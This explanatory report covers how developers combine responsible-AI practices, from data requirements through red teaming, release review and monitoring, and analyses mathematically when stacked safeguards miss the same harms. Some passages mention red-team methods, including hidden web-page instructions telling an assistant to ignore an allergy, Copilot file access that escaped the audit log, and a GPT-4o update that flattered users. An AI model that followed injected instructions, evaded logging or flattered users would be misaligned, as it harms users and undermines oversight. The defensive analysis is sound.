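# Responsible AI toolboxes: how developers combine data, measurement, evaluation and feedback tools, and whether the combination catches more harm

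## What responsible AI practices are and how a toolbox combines them

Responsible AI is the set of policies, processes and tools an organisation uses to try to keep its artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. A credit model may turn down one group of applicants more often than their finances warrant, a chatbot may give dangerous advice to a person in crisis, and a general-purpose model may help someone write malicious software. Because no single method deals with all of these harms, developers use many. They set requirements for training data, filter the data, train the model to refuse certain requests, test it, attack it on purpose, review it before release and watch how people use it afterwards. A developer's combination of methods is its toolbox.

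The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly survey of the field, defines responsible AI as practices and governance mechanisms for making systems safe, fair and beneficial, and for making them perform as intended. The definition covers properties of the system, such as fairness, privacy and factual accuracy, as well as technical control of risk and who is accountable when the system goes wrong. These aims can conflict. The report cites recent experiments in which training techniques meant to improve one of them consistently degraded others, so adding a method to a toolbox can do damage as well as good.

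### Policies, processes and tools

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, distinguishes policies, processes and tools. Policies are rules set by companies or governments. Processes are the guidelines, documentation and reviews that structure the work. Tools are software. For example, a bank that builds a model to score loan applicants might have a policy that no such model goes into use until someone has compared its error rates across groups of applicants. The form on which the team records the comparison and the meeting where they discuss it are part of a process. The program that computes the error rates is a tool, and it does little good if no rule requires anyone to run it.

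Many writers use "tool" more loosely. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an online directory run by the intergovernmental economic organisation, the word covers "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", including staff workshops and technical standards. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, also count checklists, design playbooks and audit procedures. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, distinguish frameworks, which set out what an organisation wants and why, from tools, which give concrete steps for getting there. Their inventory of 226 tools therefore contains questionnaires and guides as well as code. Because these definitions differ, counts of "responsible AI tools" from different authors are hard to compare, and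 "method" is the safer general word.

### The lifecycle

The lifecycle of an AI system runs from defining its purpose and data, through training and testing, to release, use and revision. Kuehnert and colleagues divide it into nine stages. In the first, the value proposition, a team works out what problem the system should solve and whether AI would improve on the present arrangement. During problem formulation, the team turns that need into technical choices. Impact assessments and written requirements belong to these early stages. Data collection and data processing follow, when developers document their data, check its quality and remove harmful material.

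At the next stage, statistical modelling, the team chooses a model and fits it to the data. For a language model this includes post-training, a later round of training that shapes how the model behaves and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Kuehnert and colleagues then distinguish testing, which checks whether the system runs correctly, from validation, which checks whether it performs well and fairly enough to release, although both are ordinarily called "testing". Practices for testing and validation include benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases), separate scores for different groups of people, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), audits and release reviews. Deployment puts the model into a working product, often with filters on what users type and what the model answers. In the last stage, the team monitors the product using usage records, user reports and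 incident logs.

The stages overlap in practice, and teams return to earlier ones. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which the US standards agency NIST is now revising, advises testing throughout the lifecycle and ideally starting risk management during planning and design. But Kuehnert and colleagues found that most existing tools serve designers and developers at the data and modelling stages, and few cover the value proposition or deployment. A company that builds its toolbox from available tools could easily end up with several methods for one stage and none for another.

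### Measurement and evaluation

Someone has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can say whether a method works. Measurement turns a vague concern such as "unfair" or "demeaning" into something countable. Evaluation is the judgement that follows, such as whether the system is good enough to release or needs a redesign.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply a method from the social sciences to the example of text that demeans social groups. They start with the broad idea, which people disagree about, and narrow it to an explicit definition by choosing the groups (in their example, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then the observable signs. Research on language suggests several signs, including equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They count how often each sign appears and add the counts, so a reply that twice likens a group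 to animals and once to a disease scores 3.

Developers choose instruments, the practical means of getting the counts, only after this. If people do the counting, developers must decide whether to hire linguists, members of the groups concerned or cheaper crowdworkers, and must write instructions with examples and counterexamples. They must also draw a sample of the system's output for these people to read, and how they draw it determines how far the result applies beyond the sample. The last step is to question the result. For example, a colleague might point out that the chosen signs leave out common slurs.

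That last objection affects how useful a toolbox can be. If a test's definition of harm omits slurs, a low score may mean that the system is harmless or that the test missed its worst output. A second test with the same definition would not show which, because it would miss the same words. Wallach and colleagues argue that this difficulty is greater for generative systems, which produce text or images, because the concepts being measured are more often abstract and contested. An instrument that works in one setting also needs to be checked again in another.

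### Checks and mitigations

Checks are ways to look for harm without changing the system, such as benchmarks, audits and user reports. Mitigations, such as data filtering and safety training, change the system to make harm less likely. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) includes figures that illustrate why we need to ask different questions about each.

OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that searches for such messages is a check. It doesn't make replies safer by itself, so it should be judged by whether it catches the harm. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to catch. It can also raise false alarms by flagging harmless messages. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the worrying messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 messages, 50 would contain the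 signs, and the detector would find 45 of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI also says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases.

OpenAI also retrained the model behind ChatGPT, with help from more than 170 clinicians. Retraining is a mitigation. It catches no particular conversation, and what matters is whether it reduced the harm. For conversations about suicide and self-harm the company gave three answers:

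- In real use, the rate of replies that fell short of its standards dropped by an estimated 65%.
- Clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers.
- On more than 1,000 hard test conversations, automatic scoring put the new model at 91% compliance, against 77% for the previous version. The failing share therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%.

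The comparisons use different conversations and different older models, but their results point in the same direction. They all count replies, and none follows what happened to the users. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable. The 65% figure also measures the combined effect of the new model and other safeguards OpenAI introduced with it, so it doesn't show how much the retraining contributed.

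A needless refusal is to a mitigation what a false alarm is to a detection tool. A chatbot that refused every request would score very well on a count of harmful replies, so a sound test of a mitigation also looks at ordinary use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes such a test. The company had added short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In tests that spread a suicide or self-harm risk over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on the then-default model. The company also compared everyday chats with and without the notes and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred.

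The same software can be a check or a mitigation, depending on how developers use it. A classifier that records suspicious conversations for staff to read is a check. If engineers connect it to the chatbot so that it blocks the reply, it becomes an output filter, which is a mitigation, and a false alarm then leaves a user without an answer.

### Stacking, and two meanings of "toolbox"

Stacking means using several checks or mitigations on the same system, at one or more stages of its lifecycle. Safety researchers often call it defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a first layer of training methods, a second of filters and similar controls in the product, and a third of monitoring after release, with society's capacity to absorb harm behind them. It compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where something that slips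 through a hole in one slice may be stopped by the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a typical stack as a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a content monitor.

Bengio and colleagues write that combining safeguards across stages strengthens overall protection. This could be true because one safeguard can catch what another misses, but that reasoning doesn't establish how much protection a given combination provides, which depends on where each safeguard's gaps are. They also report that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the shortage of evidence on how safeguards perform in varied real use as a key challenge for policymakers.

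The word "toolbox" has a narrow meaning, as the name of a Microsoft product, and a broad one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article on the company's research, describes its Responsible AI Toolbox, a free collection of software for finding, explaining and repairing the failures of machine learning models. Customers had been using separate packages for these jobs and asked for one interface. The company's teams connected the packages so that they could exchange data, and arranged the work as a cycle: identify a failure, diagnose its cause, mitigate it, then compare the new model with the old one, including on groups that the repair was not supposed to affect. In the broad sense, a toolbox is everything a developer uses against harm, including policies and processes, and Microsoft's software would be one toolkit within it. Judging whether methods work better together requires the broad sense,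 because a company's rules and reviewers determine what happens to the software's findings.

### From fairness toolkits to language models

Deng and colleagues write that most technology companies began active work on responsible AI in 2018. That work mainly concerned predictive models, which output a score or a category, such as the likelihood that a borrower will default. Early toolkits suited these models. Fairlearn from Microsoft, AIF360 from IBM and the What-If Tool from Google helped developers look for unequal treatment, while packages such as LIME and SHAP estimated which inputs had driven a given prediction. Microsoft later combined tools in a joint interface, which Mehrnoosh Sameki's *Responsible AI dashboard* presented as a "one-stop shop" in December 2021. In February 2023, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Mitigations and Tracker* announced two more packages for repairing failures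 and comparing the repairs.

These toolkits did not suit language models well. A loan model returns one of a few answers, so a developer can count its errors for each group of applicants, but a chatbot can return any text, and it is often unclear which group a reply affects. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to define a "fair output" and wanted ways to judge whole dialogues, which libraries built for classification did not offer. Adversarial testing, filtering and monitoring of use became central. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. By late that year at least 12 companies had published frameworks setting out the tests and mitigations they intended to apply as their models became more capable. Reported harm still rose.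 Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near-harms, up from 233 for 2024. The increase is weak evidence against the methods, because AI use also grew and the database over-represents events covered by English-language media.

### The question, and the evidence that could answer it

The main question is whether several methods together catch or reduce harms that the best single method among them would leave, and how much they add in false alarms, lost usefulness and labour. This question concerns effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using a tool and getting the desired outcome in a given setting. They distinguish it from usability, which is how easily people can use the tool. They analysed 37 publications covering evaluations of 27 tools and found that most of the evaluations dealt with usability,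 usually through small laboratory studies. Kuehnert and colleagues looked for any sign that a tool's creators had checked either property, and found such a sign for only 36.3% of the tools in their inventory.

Evidence on combinations is even scarcer, because it requires comparing the whole set with its parts. It comes from several kinds of sources, and each kind misses certain things.

| Kind of evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
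|---|---|---|
| Developers' own documents | Give the fullest account of which methods a company applies, and in what order | The company chooses what to disclose |
| Theory | Identifies the conditions under which a second method must help | Rests on assumptions about shared failures that only data can confirm |
| Controlled experiments | Isolate the effect of one method by adding or removing it while the rest stays fixed | Test cases may differ from the harms that arise in use |
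| Parallel tests of one system | Allow a direct comparison of what each method found | Problems that every method missed stay out of sight |
| Observation of real use | Covers actual users and situations | Harms may be rare, and many things change at once |
| Case reports | Trace how a particular failure got past each check | Failures attract reports and quiet successes do not, so they yield no rates |
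| Studies of developers | Record whether people use the methods, and what gets in the way | Rely mostly on interviews; Deng and colleagues counted two controlled experiments in their whole collection |

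## Company reports and standards: the order of practices from data requirements to user feedback

Microsoft and Google publish yearly reports on how they try to prevent harm from their AI systems. Both companies describe roughly the same order of work, from identifying the risks of a planned product to monitoring it after release. Microsoft arranges this work under four headings from NIST's risk management framework.

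### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's headings, which it calls functions, are govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a start-up might be building an assistant that plans a household's dinners for the week and must leave out anything a family member is allergic to. To map the risks, the team works out who will use the assistant and how it might hurt them, and notes that one wrong ingredient could put a child in hospital. To measure them, it counts how often the menus contain a forbidden ingredient. To manage them, it acts on the result, perhaps by adding a filter or deciding that the remaining risk is too high for release. Governing covers the rules and responsibilities for all of this work, including who has the authority to stop the release.

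The practices do not follow a strict order. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out the functions of its AI risk framework, NIST cautions that the actions under each function are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence. It expects organisations to govern at every stage, and to map, measure and manage risks for a particular system at particular points in its lifecycle. A team that finds a new risk while measuring has to go back and map it.

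The OECD's directory of AI policies describes the framework as voluntary in its entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. None of those deletions concerns the four functions. The overview in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* refers to a section on effectiveness, but that section describes the benefits NIST expects users to get rather than measured results.

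### How Microsoft and Google arrange their work

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) follows the four functions closely. It places the company's Responsible AI Standard under "govern". The Standard is an internal rulebook that dates from 2019 and that more than 80 employees recently helped rewrite. It now has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and extra ones for particular situations, such as software agents that act on a user's behalf. Mapping draws on a central catalogue of dozens of risks. Product teams, a central measurement group and a red team share the measuring. Managing includes filters, limits on what agents may do, and documentation for customers.

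Microsoft adds a pre-release review, which is not one of NIST's functions, and then repeats the mapping, measuring and managing once people are using the product.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes much the same work under different headings: research, policies, testing, mitigation, launch review, and monitoring and enforcement. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves new models, while other reviewers assess the applications built on them. Separate reviews make sense because a model that is safe enough for general conversation may still give wrong advice about what a child with allergies can eat.

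The companies' accounts, together with two kinds of document that researchers designed for data and models, give the following sequence.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | The system's purpose, legal duties, knowledge of its likely users | Written rules on what the data must cover, where it may come from and what to leave out |
| Data documentation | Facts about how people collected and labelled the data | A datasheet |
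| Data filtering | Raw data and rules for removing items | A smaller training set |
| Safety training | Example conversations and ratings of answers | A model that behaves differently |
| Measurement | A definition of harm and a set of test cases | Scores, overall and by group |
| Red teaming | A working system and people or programs that attack it | Examples of failures |
| Release review | Test results and a list of remaining risks | A decision to release, restrict or delay |
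| Model documentation | Intended uses, test results, known limits | A model card |
| Monitoring | Records of use | Alerts and trends |
| User feedback | Complaints and reports | Cases for staff to investigate |
| Revision | The causes of confirmed failures | New requirements, new tests and a new version |

### Data requirements, datasheets and filtering

The start-up buys access to another company's language model and plans to train it further on recipes. Its data requirements start with who and what the recipes must represent. European food law requires labels for 14 allergens, so the team asks for at least 500 recipes containing each one. Every recipe needs a recorded source and licence. Allergy details are health information, so the team may use conversations from an earlier version of the product only if the customers consented. It excludes recipes without a full list of ingredients.

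Written requirements prevent only the gaps that somebody anticipated. Here, the requirements call for 500 recipes with sesame but don't specify cuisines. Recipes that use burger buns or tahini easily fill that quota, and the collection ends up with almost none that use za'atar, a Middle Eastern seasoning that usually contains sesame seeds.

Next the team writes a datasheet. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed this document in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), taking the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. Its author answers questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. The start-up's datasheet records that a program assigned the allergen labels from a lookup table and that no dietitian checked them. A careful reader could stop the project there and ask for a check,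 and researchers have since run experiments on whether datasheets do help readers notice such problems. But the reader can't learn from the datasheet that the table lists za'atar as a plain herb, because its author doesn't know. (The mistake is an easy one, since the word is also the name of a herb.)

Filtering removes harmful material from the training data. When Microsoft trained its image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, it removed material such as explicit violence and child abuse imagery so that the models would be less likely to learn to produce it. The start-up removes articles that tell readers to cure an allergy by eating the food that causes it. Filtering works for content that is dangerous whoever receives it. But a recipe for za'atar chicken, which contains sesame, is dangerous only for the few households with a sesame allergy, so no rule based on the recipe alone can sort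 it correctly. If the team removed every recipe with sesame, the model might become worse at recognising sesame.

### Training and building the assistant

Google describes two kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The start-up uses both to teach its model to ask about allergies before planning anything, and to avoid calling a dish safe when it doesn't know the ingredients. Microsoft similarly designed Copilot Health, its assistant for medical questions, to ask follow-up questions, because a user who mentions calf pain may leave out a recent long-haul flight.

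Safety training can correct careless behaviour, but it also teaches the model its raters' mistakes. For example, a rater who doesn't know that za'atar usually contains sesame could give full marks to an answer that recommends za'atar chicken to someone with a sesame allergy.

The assistant must also remember the allergy next week. Microsoft's *Introducing Memory in Foundry Agent Service* (2025) announced a memory store for agents, with examples that include a meal-planning agent and a dairy allergy. The software extracts facts from a conversation, merges duplicates, resolves conflicts, and retrieves core facts such as allergies when a new conversation begins. An allergy could get lost at any of these steps. For instance, extraction might attach a daughter's allergy to her father, or merging might treat "no sesame this week, we've run out" as a replacement for "no sesame, ever".

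Memories can also be set to expire. Sample code in Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) gives them a default lifetime of 30 days, and a team that copied it would have to make sure that allergies didn't expire along with coffee preferences. The same update lets developers inspect and correct stored memories, and lets users tell an agent to remember or forget something. Microsoft also recommends in its safety guidance that developers log every change to a memory, which would help the start-up find out whether the assistant had forgotten an allergy or never stored it. The only result in the update is an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks when agents could also store procedures that had worked before. That result measures how reliably agents finish tasks, not how often they would lose an allergy.

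Finally, the start-up adds an output filter that checks every menu against the household's allergies before anyone sees it. The filter uses the same lookup table as the data labels.

### Measurement and red teaming

The team now tests the whole product with 1,400 requests, 100 for each allergen, and finds a forbidden ingredient in 14 menus. The overall pass rate is 99%, but 12 of the 14 failures involve sesame, so the assistant fails on 12% of the requests for sesame-free menus. The engineers find that the filter didn't recognise "tahini". They add the word and repeat the test, and every menu passes.

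The program that scores the menus also relies on the lookup table. A perfect score means that the menus match the table, so the za'atar chicken passes along with everything else. Microsoft's transparency report says its researchers found related weaknesses in tests of language models, including "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in tests where one AI system grades another. A test has a validity gap when its score doesn't reflect what its users want to know.

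Microsoft's documentation for its 365 Copilot assistant distinguishes red teaming, which looks for failures nobody has listed, from systematic measurement, which repeats known cases to obtain a rate. Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Microsoft's red team carried out more than 100 operations. These totals give an idea of effort, but a Google "exercise" may not resemble a Microsoft "operation", and neither total counts problems found or fixed.

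The start-up's red teamers mention an allergy in the middle of a long story, claim that it has gone away, and ask the assistant to adapt a web page containing hidden instructions to ignore the allergy. They find several failures this way, but because they went looking for them, they can't say how often ordinary users would encounter them. Their findings also depend on what they know. A tester who grew up eating za'atar might have found the problem quickly, but the team had no such tester.

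Developers can easily forget a red teamer's findings by the time they build the next version. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes RAMPART, a tool that turns such findings into tests developers can repeat.

### Release review and model cards

Microsoft gives extra scrutiny to what it calls sensitive uses. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The meal planner would probably qualify because of the risk of injury. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the company handled more than 450 of these cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. These totals don't show how many products the reviewers changed or stopped.

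Reviewers can notice that a team skipped a test, or decide that a known risk is unacceptable. But they mostly rely on evidence from earlier steps, and the start-up's reviewers see a perfect score. Even when the evidence is mixed, reviewers may decide badly, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

A gradual release limits the damage from such mistakes. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, through an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It released Copilot Health first to selected adults in the United States. A small trial may still miss rare harms. If one person in 500 has a sesame allergy, a trial with 1,000 people will include about two people with the allergy, and they may never ask for a Middle Eastern dinner, which often contains sesame.

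At release the start-up also publishes a model card, a short document describing the model's intended uses, how developers tested it, how results differ between groups, and its known limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Microsoft has extended the idea to whole products and published 20 cards for applications and platforms in the first part of 2026. The start-up states in its card that most of its test dishes were European or American. This could help a catering company that wants to use the assistant in Beirut, but a parent cooking dinner is unlikely to read it.

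### Monitoring and user reports

After release, Google combines automated monitoring with human review, studies its usage logs, asks users for feedback and follows reports from social media and trusted partners. The start-up logs menus and the allergies that applied to them, so its staff can spot sudden changes, such as a rise in blocked menus after an update. The log doesn't record what happened when a family ate the meal, and a family that had a frightening experience may delete the app without reporting it.

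Microsoft's transparency report describes a gap in monitoring that a second logging system helped staff investigate. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log that customers rely on. A separate logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries in that system, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that customers had come to harm, and repaired the audit log. Outside research and internal logging complemented each other here, though this is a single example that the company chose to publish.

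User reports can reveal harms that no one at the company imagined, but they are incomplete because people have to notice a problem, connect it to the AI system and report it. In 2025 Microsoft's Security Response Center, which investigates reported problems, received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The most frequent subjects were malicious use, weapons-related risks and command injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a program. A channel like this attracts security researchers and may receive far fewer reports from people who got a bad answer to an ordinary question.

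### From a missed allergen to a new test

Suppose a mother writes to the start-up that the assistant suggested za'atar chicken although her daughter is allergic to sesame. If the process works, her message leads to changes much earlier in the sequence:

1. Support staff attach the menu, the stored allergy and the software version to her report, and reproduce the mistake.
2. An engineer traces it to the lookup table and finds the same error for other seasonings that often contain sesame, such as dukkah and furikake.
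3. The team writes a new data requirement. Every sauce and seasoning mix must come with a list of its components from a source independent of the table, and the recipes must cover the cuisines that use these mixes.
4. Testers write new requests that involve seasoning mixes, and a dietitian decides which menus are acceptable. They run the test on the old version first. If the old version passes, the test has failed to reproduce the fault.
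5. Engineers correct the table and the labels, retrain the model if necessary, and repeat all the earlier tests in case the repair damaged something else. They then update the datasheet and the model card.

Software can help with the fourth step. Microsoft's ASSERT, released in June 2026, takes a written rule such as "never suggest a dish containing a listed allergen", breaks it into kinds of violation, generates test cases and scores the system's behaviour. Developers can run these tests before and after release. Someone still has to add the fact that za'atar contains sesame, because tests generated from the old table would contain the same mistake.

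The chain has several weak points. The start-up may have deleted the conversation for privacy reasons, which leaves the engineer with a complaint and nothing to reproduce. Staff may also send the complaint to the wrong place. Microsoft classed 28% of the cases reported to it in 2025 as "not a vulnerability". That may often be correct for a security team, but a missed allergen isn't a security vulnerability either, so someone has to be responsible for problems outside that category.

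A hurried repair is perhaps the most likely failure. An engineer takes five minutes to add "za'atar" to the filter's list of blocked words and closes the case, but "dukkah" stays off the list until another family finds the problem. The data requirement doesn't change, so the next version of the training data has the same gap.

Information also gets lost between companies. If the error lies in the purchased language model, the start-up can't retrain it and must persuade the supplier to act. Under Microsoft's rules for using other companies' AI applications, its teams are to assess incidents and user feedback and pass them back to the developer "where appropriate", which leaves room for judgement. A supplier with thousands of customers may also give one missing spice a low priority. Company reports describe feedback loops in general terms, so it's hard to know how often a complaint leads to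 a change in the training data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes many of these steps compulsory for some systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage risks throughout the lifecycle, check their data for gaps and bias, write technical documentation, keep logs, allow for human oversight, test accuracy and robustness, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most powerful models must also do adversarial testing. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Those for most high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed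 postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Microsoft's 2026 report still describes enforcement timelines as uncertain, so developers need to check the Act's current text for the date that applies to them. The meal planner probably doesn't count as high-risk, because the Act doesn't list meal planning as a high-risk use. Its maker would mainly have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, and the Act would not require it to test for sesame.

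### Microsoft's image models: several layers and few numbers

Of the case studies in Microsoft's transparency report, the one on MAI-Image-1 comes closest to testing the effect of combining practices. The developers identified three main risks: explicit violence, nudity and dangers to children. They filtered the training data, then tested the finished model in stages, adding safeguards as they went.

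The developers first tested the model without outside filters. It produced some harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The developers then switched on filters for prompts and images and tried a collection of adversarial prompts. A few doubtful images still got through, so they added more detectors. On a public benchmark, the expanded safeguards blocked additional images, and Microsoft describes the ones that remained as highly ambiguous.

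The final review covered child safety. The model sometimes drew children when the prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

This is better evidence than a list of practices, because Microsoft observed the same model with and without its filters and reported a drawback as well as a benefit. The public benchmark is also a fairer test of the new detectors than the company's own prompts, because Microsoft added the detectors in response to those prompts. But the case study doesn't give the rate of harmful images at any stage or the number of images wrongly blocked. "A limited set" of harmful outputs from the unprotected model could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand. For MAI-Image-2, the company says staff examined more than 2,000 images by hand, but it describes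 the potentially harmful ones only as a "very small number".

The other accounts have similar gaps. More than 250 clinicians and members of the public evaluated Copilot Health, but the case study doesn't include their scores. Tests of Copilot Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other risks, but the account doesn't include a measurement or a baseline. Google's case study of its Gemini 3 model reports less flattery and more resistance to malicious instructions hidden in content, also without figures.

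Microsoft's *Principles and approach* web page lists four further case studies, on agent memory, Microsoft 365 Copilot, a small model that operates computers, and a browsing assistant. All four concern products the company later released, so they are less useful for judging whether release reviews prevent harm than a case study of a rejected product would be.

Company documents are therefore good evidence of what developers say they do. They are also fairly good evidence that certain steps exist, since outsiders can look for a published model card or a named review team. They seldom compare results with and without a practice. Such a comparison would be easy for the image filters. Microsoft could run the same 10,000 prompts, some harmful and some innocent, with each filter off in turn, and publish how many harmful images the remaining filters let through and how many innocent ones they blocked.

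Testing the effect of filtering the training data would be much harder. Someone would have to train a second image model on the unfiltered data, which would be very expensive, and illegal if the data contains images of child abuse.

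## Theory: when a second method catches what the first one misses

The argument for stacking, or defence in depth, comes from safety engineering. No single protection is reliable enough, so engineers use several, and an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. A nuclear plant, for example, has dependable equipment, instruments that detect faults, and emergency plans.

The psychologist James Reason examined disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of a ferry that left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). Each disaster had several causes, none of which would have been enough alone. In *Human error* (2000), Reason compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese, an analogy that AI safety researchers now often cite. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, and harm usually follows only when the holes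 in many slices line up for a moment.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much combining techniques could reduce risk if they fail independently. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If all ten fail in exactly the same situations, the risk is 10%, so the single technique would be safer.

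The argument has three premises: each method can detect or prevent the harm, one success is enough to stop it, and the methods fail on different cases. A filter on users' messages doesn't meet the first premise if the danger comes from instructions hidden in a document that the chatbot looks up. The last premise is the hardest to meet. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in the metaphor as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance. But a word filter that misses a certain misspelling will miss it every time, and so will any other filter with the same word list. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct".

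### The joint miss rate

If two methods judge the same harmful cases, the share that both miss is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses. It is zero if a miss by one method makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. The first term is the simple multiplication from the Swiss cheese argument, and the second corrects it for overlap. For two methods that each miss 20% of 1,000 harmful cases, the formula gives these results:

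| Correlation | Cases both miss | Joint miss rate | First method's 200 misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| 0 | 40 | 4% | 160 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 12% | 80 |
| 1 | 200 | 20% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second method misses 60% of the cases that the first misses and 10% of those that the first catches. When two methods have equal miss rates, the correlation is the difference between these two percentages.

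Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that a correlated second method still helps if it catches anything the first misses. At a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the missed cases from 200 to 120 in 1,000. Whether the second method is worth the money depends on the alternatives, since improving the first method until it missed only 12% would achieve the same.

The correlation between two methods' misses is harder to interpret when their miss rates differ. If one method misses 5% and the other 20%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.46. At that value, the weaker method misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing, even though 0.46 looks moderate.

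*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compares pairs of safeguards that check a software agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two model judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, nearly five times the 1.1% expected under independence, though the second judge still caught about half of the actions the first missed.

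The result probably overstates how well the rules work, because their developers had used most of the test cases to tune or patch them. On a separate collection, the rules missed 52.9%, and pairs of rules and a judge were only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

### The cost in false alarms

Adding checks also adds false alarms. Suppose either of two checks can block a chatbot's reply, and each wrongly blocks 10% of harmless replies. If the false alarms are independent, 90% of harmless replies pass the first check and 90% of those pass the second, so the two checks together let 81% through and block 19%. Ten such checks would block 65%.

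Overlap helps with false alarms, because if both checks wrongly flag the same 10% of harmless replies, the total stays at 10%. Ideally, the checks would miss different harmful replies but wrongly flag the same harmless ones. Developers could also block a reply only when both checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, this would reduce false alarms to 1%, but if each check misses 20% of harmful replies, 36% would get through.

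When harm is rare, adding a second check can produce far more false alarms than extra catches. In the earlier example of 100,000 ChatGPT messages, 50 contained signs of suicidal thoughts. A check that misses 20% of these would miss ten, and a second, independent check with the same miss rate would reduce that to two. But if each check wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages, the second would also flag about 9,000 that the first did not. That might be acceptable if a flag only adds a helpline number to the reply, but not if it ends the conversation.

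### Why methods miss the same cases

Programs developed separately can still fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write their own version of a program from the same specification, without communicating with each other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in the failures.

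One likely cause is an ambiguity or omission in the specification, which leads everyone to make the same mistake. In a responsible AI toolbox, the definition of harm serves as the specification. The meal planner's data labels, filter and tests all missed the sesame in za'atar because they relied on the same lookup table.

Shared gaps in training data have a similar effect. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of Telugu, an Indian language, typed in Latin letters. If the filter on users' messages and the filter on answers both fail on such text, the developer can't estimate how often both will miss harm in India by multiplying their miss rates for English.

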